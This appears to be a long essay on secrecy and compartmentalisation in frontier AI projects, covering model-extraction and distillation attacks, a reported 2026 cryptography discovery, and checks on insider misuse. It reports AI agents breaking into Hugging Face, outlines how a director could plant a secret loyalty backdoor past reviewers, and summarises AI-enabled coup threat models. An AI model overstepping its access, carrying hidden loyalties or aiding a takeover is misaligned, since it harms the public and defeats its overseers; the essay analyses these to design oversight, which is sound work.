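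Dobson and Selden chose implosion, the harder of the two wartime designs, because the other seemed too easy. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years, they had a design. The experts judged it credible, and the two men later learned that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

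Los Alamos had needed over 2,500 people, but the young physicists knew from the start that implosion worked, and they had two decades of published physics and better computers. They also got reliable test results without running any tests, which a real outsider would not. They produced only a design on paper and had no plutonium. This was a single trial with capable people, but it makes it hard to argue that classification was still keeping the basic design from a competent government.

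In the late 1970s the journalist Howard Morland pieced together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works from encyclopaedia articles, visits to weapons plants and interviews. In March 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to block publication, arguing that public facts could become secret when combined. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information.

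Landwehr's aggregation problem, in which harmless pieces become sensitive when combined, thus arises outside the project as well as inside it. An AI company reveals such pieces in job advertisements, conference talks, hardware orders, and the speed and price of its products. It can review each new disclosure but can't withdraw the old ones, and a rival can now use an AI model to read all of them.

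### What a product gives away

Outsiders can work out part of a commercial model's design from its answers, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 with OpenAI's models. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers, perhaps 2,000 of them, into a score for each of many thousands of possible next tokens. If a model had only two internal numbers and three possible tokens, all its scores would lie on a flat plane, and anyone who plotted enough of them would see the plane. Carlini's team used the same reasoning to count the internal numbers of models whose design OpenAI had kept secret. For less than $20 in fees, they recovered the last layer of two small models.

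That was one layer out of many, and OpenAI changed its service afterwards. A rival can get much more from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The rival acquires the ability without learning how the developer produced it.

When DeepSeek published R1, it also reported training a smaller public model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. That model solved 73% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size, trained directly with a method like R1's, solved 47%. In this comparison, a small model gained more from the stronger model's answers than from its training method.

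Compartments can't prevent distillation, in which outsiders train their own model on the original model's answers. A developer can make this harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. It can also keep the model for its own use, so that outsiders can't get its answers at all. A project worried about an AGI might accept that, although it then couldn't sell access to the model.

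### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length and published charts in which accuracy rose with more training and thinking time. It kept the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, with weights that anyone could download and a paper describing the method. R1 scored slightly higher than the full version of o1 on a mathematics competition. At almost the same time, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented a model trained in a similar way.

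The secret lasted longer than a count from the release suggests. Journalists reported on OpenAI's secret reasoning project, then known as Q*, in November 2023. OpenAI therefore kept the work inside the company for at least ten months, and R1 appeared about fourteen months after those first reports. Replication went much faster once the product was on sale and everyone could see that the idea worked.

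OpenAI and DeepSeek dispute how much DeepSeek copied. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers later said they had not deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its underlying model contained some. Distillation may well have improved that underlying model. It is a less convincing explanation for R1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and other groups soon got the same effect in small models by following DeepSeek's paper.

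Whatever happened with R1, rivals now distil on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

### How far ahead are the leading companies?

Another measure of how long secrets last is the time models with public weights take to match the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the delay at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different method, at about three months in October 2025. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones.

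These figures may overstate the followers' progress. A developer can tune a model to do well on the tests, and one that distils the leader's model is partly borrowing the leader's progress. The figures also measure ability rather than knowledge of methods, so a follower may reach the same score by another route without learning the leader's secret. But someone who wants to misuse a model needs the ability, however the developer achieved it.

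In 2026, a safety researcher outside the companies estimated that seeing public information and industry gossip from up to about two and a half months in the future would be as useful as access to one company's current private information. The median estimate from company staff was similar. The researcher thought training methods contributed least to this knowledge gap, because models with public weights reveal so much about them. Staff had the largest advantage over outsiders in knowing how their companies train models to behave safely.

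The estimate concerns information that helps with safety work, so it may be too low for someone trying to build a rival model. An employee can also run experiments on the company's machines, which teaches more than reading about other people's experiments. The researcher is unusually well connected and occasionally hears what sound like leaks of important secrets, so the gap must be wider for a stranger. The researcher expects the gap to grow for all outsiders if a company pulls ahead by using AI to do its research, because the company would feel less pressure to release its models.

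### The encryption weakness of 2026

In late 2026 two American companies made nearly the same discovery about elliptic-curve cryptography within weeks of each other, and this time the government tried to contain it. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messages, banking apps and digital wallets. A computer adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, which is easy to do, but an eavesdropper who sees the result should not be able to work out the number. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller had invented the method itself independently of each other in 1985.

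The New York Times reported on 7 December that AI models had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI reproduced much of the result and that the finding doesn't establish a breach of Bitcoin, banks or communications systems. The weakness affects only a weaker version of the method, and the public doesn't know how serious it is. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws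 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had "separately" found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The statement did not name the affected method. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

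The companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines, so outsiders cannot judge how independent the two discoveries were. If OpenAI's researchers knew nothing of Anthropic's result, two groups with similar models found the same weakness at most two months apart, based on the reported dates. If they had heard that elliptic curves were worth attacking, they had the kind of hint that Hiroshima gave Soviet physicists. Either way, Anthropic's access lists could not keep the finding exclusive. But OpenAI is one of Anthropic's best-equipped rivals, so most others would have needed longer.

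### A pause and proposed clearances

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One of its fears was that China might steal the work.

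Accounts of what followed differ. Reuters' two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused. Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei writes that it's unclear whether all of them paused, and the companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA told The New York Times that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies on defence. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the agency was still disputing that it was slowing AI. The accounts may be compatible, since halting one line of research need not slow AI in general.

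The NSA was also considering rules that would bring government-style compartments into the companies. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not find out whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

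Clearance requirements would burden foreign staff most, and the companies employ many of them. One source said that some cryptographers from outside the United States might be forbidden to read their own work once it was classified. Such a rule would remove from the project the people best able to explain the work. Because they already know it, the rule would add little protection unless they also agreed to stop working on the subject elsewhere.

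OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. In their joint statement, the companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

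The last attempt at comparable controls was in the 1990s, when the US government tried and failed to limit the use and export of strong encryption. But those controls targeted finished programs that many people already had and could copy. A method that only a few dozen people know is easier to contain, at least until someone else discovers it.

### How the secret came out

According to VandeHei, the secret held for months while only the companies and the government knew it. Details began to emerge when the government had to warn everyone else. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) recounts that on 2 December the NSA announced that unnamed AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems currently in use. The next day the Financial Times named the two companies. On 5 December the companies said that the flaw was mathematical, that the new standards were safe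 and that lattices were not involved. Those statements let anyone who knew the subject rule out most candidates. Two days later The New York Times named elliptic curves.

Officials and companies had good reasons for each disclosure, since users needed to know that they should change their encryption and that the replacements were sound. But every reassurance about one system narrowed the search for the weak one. This was partly an ordinary leak, because the newspaper got the final piece from its sources. Still, a foreign laboratory could have learned from five days of public statements alone that a weakness existed and roughly where to look for it.

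A project that discovers a danger in its own AI system would face the same difficulty. If outsiders have to act to protect themselves, someone has to tell them enough to make them act.

### What a few months are worth

The usual reply is that a delay can be worth having even if the secret eventually comes out. In the encryption case, companies can use the time to install the new standards, making more systems safe before anyone else can exploit the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish the most critical ones earlier.

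It is less clear whether the delay is long enough. As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic found the weakness in October 2026 and a Chinese laboratory with models 90 days behind would find it 90 days later, in January 2027. That would be up to five months before the two companies expect to finish, and most organisations will probably be slower. A foreign laboratory might need longer because it has less computing power or hasn't thought of looking, but the December announcements may have given it the idea.

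The delay also protects some things better than others. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*). Installing new encryption this year will not protect a message they recorded last year if it uses the vulnerable method. A few months' delay helps only if the message is no longer sensitive by the time they can read it. Elliptic curves also protect digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a payment is genuine. An attacker can't go back and forge last year's payment, so replacing the method before the attacker learns how to break it is enough to protect signatures.

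Pausing research also slows the lab that pauses. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the estimated 90-day American lead also holds for cryptography, that is about two-thirds of it. Anthropic would keep its existing finding from rivals a little longer, but give them time to make the next one first. Restricting who can read a finding causes much less delay, if any, because the people on the list can keep working.

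The need for computing power adds to the protection. The companies thought they would need a great deal of it to break encryption with their mathematics, so a criminal who learned the method might still be unable to use it. A state or a large company can rediscover most secrets in AI, but a small group usually can't, however clever its members are, because training a frontier model also requires expensive hardware.

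This protection is weaker for methods that improve a finished model. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained a public model to reason at length using only 1,000 examples, which contained reasoning distilled from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released less than five months earlier.

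Secrecy also stops working when someone with enough computers to train a model publishes its weights. Small groups then get the ability without rediscovering anything or training a large model. The estimates of three months to a year for public models are therefore a better guide than the cost of training to how long secrecy can keep an ability from small groups. An AGI project's secrets might last longer if the few organisations able to rebuild the system agreed not to publish it.

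### When AI does the research

If AI systems do more of the research, rivals will need less time to rediscover a secret. If AI made every laboratory's research five times as fast, a method that a rival would have found in ten months would stay exclusive for only two. Defences don't speed up as much, because banks and hospitals still have to replace equipment, test it and train people. Withholding a method might therefore no longer give them enough time to install new encryption.

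But two months would also matter more, and for a while a secret could be worth much more than it is today. At five times the speed, a three-month lead is what used to be fifteen months of work. If the leader does not release its models, rivals can't distil them or learn from how they behave, and may not even know which abilities are possible.

Computing power also becomes more important when AI agents do the research. A rival with many computers and a capable model can set thousands of agents to search for a missing method, including by trying ideas that a human team would not have time to try. Automated research therefore makes it harder to keep secrets from large, well-equipped rivals, though it may leave small groups with few computers even less able to train a frontier system.

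Small groups could still use the automated researcher if a company sells access to it. The weakness in elliptic curves was found using models that the companies had not yet released, and a customer might find it again by asking a released version the right questions. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. No company can enforce such safeguards on a model whose weights anyone can download.

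## Does it stop misuse by the people who run the project?

Dividing the know-how mainly restrains employees. It does much less to restrain a director who decides who joins each group, and it may even help that director misuse the project.

Suppose a director wants an AGI that secretly obeys them. The director asks the data group for a few thousand examples in which the model follows one account's instructions without question, and says the account is for testing. The training group mixes these examples in with the rest of the data. The group that checks the finished model receives a list of accounts to skip. Each step looks routine to the people who carry it out. Anyone who saw all three steps would probably be suspicious, but only the integrators, whom the director chose, can see them all.

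Bell and LaPadula's rule doesn't prevent misuse by the people who run the project, because the computer only enforces the access lists it has, and the director can usually appoint the people who maintain those lists.

A project that reduces the number of people who could leak its secrets to a rival also reduces the number who could expose a leader's plan to misuse it. The formula for leaks also gives the chance that somebody reports such a plan, because reporting it is a kind of leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who understands the plan has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 99% if 100 people understand it, but 23% if only five integrators do.

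Google's Dragonfly project, a censored search engine for China, shows how this can happen without any malicious plan. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018 and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. It later reported that managers had shut security and privacy staff out of key meetings. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work, and Google eventually dropped the project. Secrecy failed partly because even a few hundred people were too many to keep the project secret.

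### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

An AGI project might not need a few hundred people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI systems to do so much of the research that fewer people would have to know than in earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier ability three to nine months after they have it. He predicts that they would try to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build more powerful systems, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up, and a government that might shut them down. He expects that only a few teams in an internal silo, together with the leadership and security staff, would know what the latest systems could do.

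Three to nine months is a reasonable guess. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it had kept its work on reasoning models inside the company for at least ten months, but the project was unfinished at the start of that period. *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 essay on what outside safety researchers can use, predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

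In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The executives and officials would also have to decide who may use the system and for what. The company's lawyers might want it to win lawsuits, and its security team might want it to identify leakers. Someone would have to settle whose orders it follows if the company and the government disagree.

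He thinks even leaders with bad intentions would bring in the president early. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. One who already knew about it, and had agreed that it must be kept from China, would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that this group builds superhuman systems with goals it didn't intend, while believing they are safe. If the systems do obey, a tiny group has unprecedented power over everyone else, whether or not its members planned it. They might worry about being tried for earlier reckless decisions, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

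He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race to AGI. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The strength of this argument depends on how well the compartments keep out foreign spies. If they fail, secrecy mostly hides the project from people who might object, but if they work, it also gains time. Kokotajlo is probably right that a foreign government would learn that an ability exists, since one talkative insider could reveal it. His case is weaker for the details of a large training pipeline, which are much harder to pass on.

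A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raises a different objection, that publicity wouldn't spread power because whoever chooses the system's goals would still hold it. The commenter adds that if the developers tried to let the public choose, the government could take over. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would decide, but hopes they would decide differently with many more people watching and arguing. That is plausible for a company that needs customers and staff, but less so for one that no longer needs either.

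### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and a large workforce to keep the economy going. A coup can fail if enough of these people refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove the need for these people's cooperation by doing their jobs.

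The Forethought report describes three ways in which AI makes a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that seem to serve everyone but are loyal to them. For example, military robots might pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
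- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design while nobody else does.

A group might use these advantages to take over the existing armed forces or build its own. An elected leader could use the same advantages to weaken courts, legislatures and elections from within.

Compartments make little difference to the first of these, because a president who automates the army does so in public. They make a secret loyalty easier to plant, as in the example of the director and the test account. A strict access list also gives the people at the top of it exclusive access. Tightening the list leaves fewer people outside the leadership who know what the system can do or could use it to resist.

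Davidson and colleagues still want AI projects to have security strong enough to hold even against senior executives, because a thief or a manager working alone could also plant a secret loyalty. To limit secrecy, they say a project should disclose what its models can do and how it uses its computing power, and share access to its most capable systems with several independent parties. They also advise governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

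No one has staged such a coup, so the Forethought report bases its argument on how AI might change the jobs of soldiers and officials. How seriously to take that argument depends mostly on whether AI will be able to replace nearly all of them, because if a leader still needs thousands of people, each of them can refuse.

### What safety researchers can't see

Compartments also make honest mistakes harder to find. A summary like Dr. Chen's is enough for choosing data, but a safety reviewer who receives one relies on the people under review to know what matters and include it. At Oak Ridge, neither the workers nor the people who briefed them knew which facts were dangerous to leave out.

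Some checks need material from several compartments. To find secret loyalties, Davidson and colleagues recommend examining the model, its training data and the code that trained it. A reviewer with only the data might see odd examples and accept the explanation that they are for testing. A reviewer with only the model would have to guess which user account triggers the hidden behaviour.

The number of reviewers matters too. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. Thirty reviewers would have a 45% chance of finding it, and 300 would almost certainly find it. Kokotajlo expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The real gain from adding reviewers would be smaller than in this calculation because people with similar training tend to miss the same things, which is also a reason to include reviewers from outside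 the company.

Outsiders can study only the models they can access, and a delay in access that is harmless today could matter much more later. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecast of how much AI speeds up software research. In June 2028, the best internal models make research 2.8 times as fast, while models three months older make it twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and nine. With the same three-month delay, insiders would therefore work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about nine times as fast in February 2029. These numbers come from a model of very rapid progress and probably exaggerate the gap, because AI may help less with most safety work than with software.

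Employees could fall behind in the same way. A commenter on the essay thinks a leading company might limit its best model to an ever smaller group of staff, possibly in a secret silo. Its own safety researchers would then lack access to the model, just as people outside the company do.

### The case for keeping the secrets

People who favour secrecy can accept much of this and still think openness is worse. A company has perhaps ten people at the top, and most of them probably don't want to seize power. Publishing a dangerous technique makes it available to everyone who can use it, including some people who certainly want to cause harm. Even Kokotajlo's limited form of openness would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the internal models. If each had a 0.1% chance of misusing that access in a given year, there would be about ten cases a year.

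Those ten people could do far less than a director could. They wouldn't have the weights, only an account that the company could close, and the company would record what they did. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggests limiting how much each researcher can use the model and having people check about one conversation in a thousand. Someone who needs only one answer might still get it before anyone checked.

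The other argument for secrecy is that it protects a project's lead, without which the project has no time to be cautious. Suppose a project is nine months ahead and plans to spend six of them testing its system before using it widely. If a rival steals the recipe and the lead shrinks to two months, the project must cut the testing short or let the rival overtake it. This matters most to people who share Yudkowsky's fear that the next group to build AGI would lose control of it.

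Disclosure could also shorten the lead. One objection in the same discussion is that Kokotajlo's measures would show rivals which research directions work, help them raise money and let them train on the model's answers. Kokotajlo expects project leaders to exaggerate this harm, and he claims that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. That claim is too strong, because DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that rivals move faster once they know that something works and can try it. It may still hold for a state that has spies in the project.

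The two sides worry about different people, and both can be right. A project may need to keep its methods from thieves while letting outsiders know what its leaders are doing. Kokotajlo now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists can't get the weights.

### Publishing what a system can do

Under this compromise, the project would publish test results, safety arguments and rules for the system's use, and keep the recipe and the weights secret. Kokotajlo suggests that a company start publishing its best internal scores once its models reach a set level on agreed tests. The company would also maintain a public safety case, a document that explains why it believes its systems aren't endangering anyone, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval.

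Large companies already publish test results when they release a model. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to issue a report when they release a new frontier model. For unreleased models, they must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The public doesn't receive that summary, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to announce an ability when it first appears. Kokotajlo's three to nine months could therefore pass without the public learning anything.

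Abilities can't be fully separated from methods either, because news that something is possible can itself be a hint, as it was after Hiroshima. A project could report a broad level of ability instead of exact results, but that would give both rivals and critics less information.

Test scores also don't show what leaders do with a system. A company could publish every score on time while its chief executive used the model to plan a takeover of a government. Disclosing how the company uses its computing power, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would help, since a large secret effort would leave a gap in the accounts. But a leader who needs only strategic advice wouldn't use enough computing power for anyone to notice.

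Voluntary disclosure is most likely to fail when the news is bad. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The piece is openly critical of OpenAI, but it is hard to dispute its broader point that a company that chooses what to report can leave out whatever embarrasses its leaders.

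### Letting evaluators cross the divisions

Outside evaluators with access to several compartments could check what a company doesn't volunteer. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for independent evaluation and a board committee to review reports on each company's internal controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one announced any way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The news site Axios summed up the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves" (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

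Outside evaluators' access to models varies. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, participants say that OpenAI let METR test its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual safeguards before release. At that time, Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not have access to a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable without the filters that block some questions about AI research. The European code of practice expects companies to give evaluators versions with minimal safeguards, but it binds only the companies that sign it. SB 53 requires developers to state how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

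Evaluators who see everything are integrators, so they add to the risk of a leak. On the earlier figures, adding ten of them to five internal integrators would raise the yearly chance of everything leaking from 0.5% to 1.5%. A project can limit the increase by giving evaluators only the access they need. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires only the model. Checking it for secret loyalties also requires the training data and code, but two or three people working inside the company's offices might be enough. They should come from an organisation the director can't hire or dismiss.

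The company can also hide things from evaluators. An evaluator who tests three models has no way of knowing that a fourth exists in another compartment. METR also has its own strict rules for keeping companies' secrets, so it can't always say publicly what access it has. A METR employee in the same discussion guessed that it would first complain to the company, and would go to the government if a lack of access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe. That is reassuring about METR, but the decision to go to the government would still be made by an evaluator that depends on the company for future access.

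A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily rules on sensitive information can conflict with outside review. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". About three weeks later, and two days after the White House meeting, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Koch recounts that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers say talking to outside groups was part of their jobs.

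OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, says that she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and that she reported it within minutes. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Whatever happened, staff who deal with evaluators will now wonder how much they may tell them. A written list of what evaluators may see, which a manager can't shorten during an investigation, would protect the staff and the company's real secrets.

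### A second approval for leaders

Multi-party authorisation could stop a leader from acting alone. When Anthropic tightened security for its strongest models in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to the weights. RAND's ISL4 likewise requires two approvals before material leaves a compartment. Neither rule is designed mainly to restrain a chief executive. Similarly, two officers must launch an American land-based missile together, but the president can order the launch without anyone's consent.

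A rule that binds leaders would have to cover what they do with the system as well as who may copy it. For example, it could require them to get approval from someone outside the leadership before removing a model's safeguards, retraining it to follow new orders or devoting a large share of the computers to an unlisted project. The computers should enforce this, because a director can ignore a written policy more easily than get around a missing key. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a chief executive to get a second person's approval before using an internal model.

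When a second person must approve an order, it matters a great deal whether the leader can choose that person. Suppose each of ten deputies independently has a 10% chance of going along with a harmful order. The leader has a 10% chance of getting approval if only one particular deputy can give it, but a 65% chance if the leader can ask all ten in turn. The leader loses this advantage if the first deputy who refuses also reports the request, so requiring a second approval works much better when people can safely report what they were asked to do.

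Boards are supposed to provide this kind of check, but it can fail, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. People disagree about whether the board was right, but either way, a chief executive whom the staff will follow can defeat a board that has only formal authority. The committees in the White House accord would have even less authority, since their task is to review reports that the company itself has prepared.

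### Protecting people who speak up

Legal protection for whistleblowers is most valuable when few people know the secret. In the earlier example, each of five integrators had a 5% chance of reporting the director's plan. If protection raised that to 20%, the chance that at least one would report it would rise from 23% to 67%. If 100 people knew about the plan, someone would almost certainly report it even without protection.

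Employees can risk a lot by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

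California's SB 53 goes further. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company's officers and directors normally receive these reports, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

The law's definitions are less suitable. Its protection for warnings about danger covers catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An executive who used AI to take control of a government without violence might cause neither. The protection also covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. In a compartmented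 project, the person best placed to recognise a leader's plan might be an integrator who combines data and code, but an engineer in that job may not qualify.

A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass these proposals. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but this helps only if the leader's conduct breaches that act.

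Even under a good law, people can't report evidence they can't see from inside their compartment. An engineer who suspects misuse has to ask about other groups' work, and at ISL3 an unusual request alerts the company's own security staff. She could easily lose her access before she learns enough to make a credible report. A project could let her send a partial suspicion to an outside inspector cleared for every compartment. The inspector could compare it with reports from other groups, so people who had each noticed one odd instruction wouldn't need to find each other.

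The inspector would also need to be independent of anyone who might be part of the plan. If a president and a company's leaders are working together, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, an office that answers to the president offers little protection. Reporting to Congress or a court would be safer. Government clearances, which the NSA was considering for cryptography work, could make this harder, because someone who takes classified information to an uncleared person may be committing a crime. A project that adopts clearances would have to name in advance the legislators or judges its staff may approach, and give those officials enough technical help to understand what they hear.
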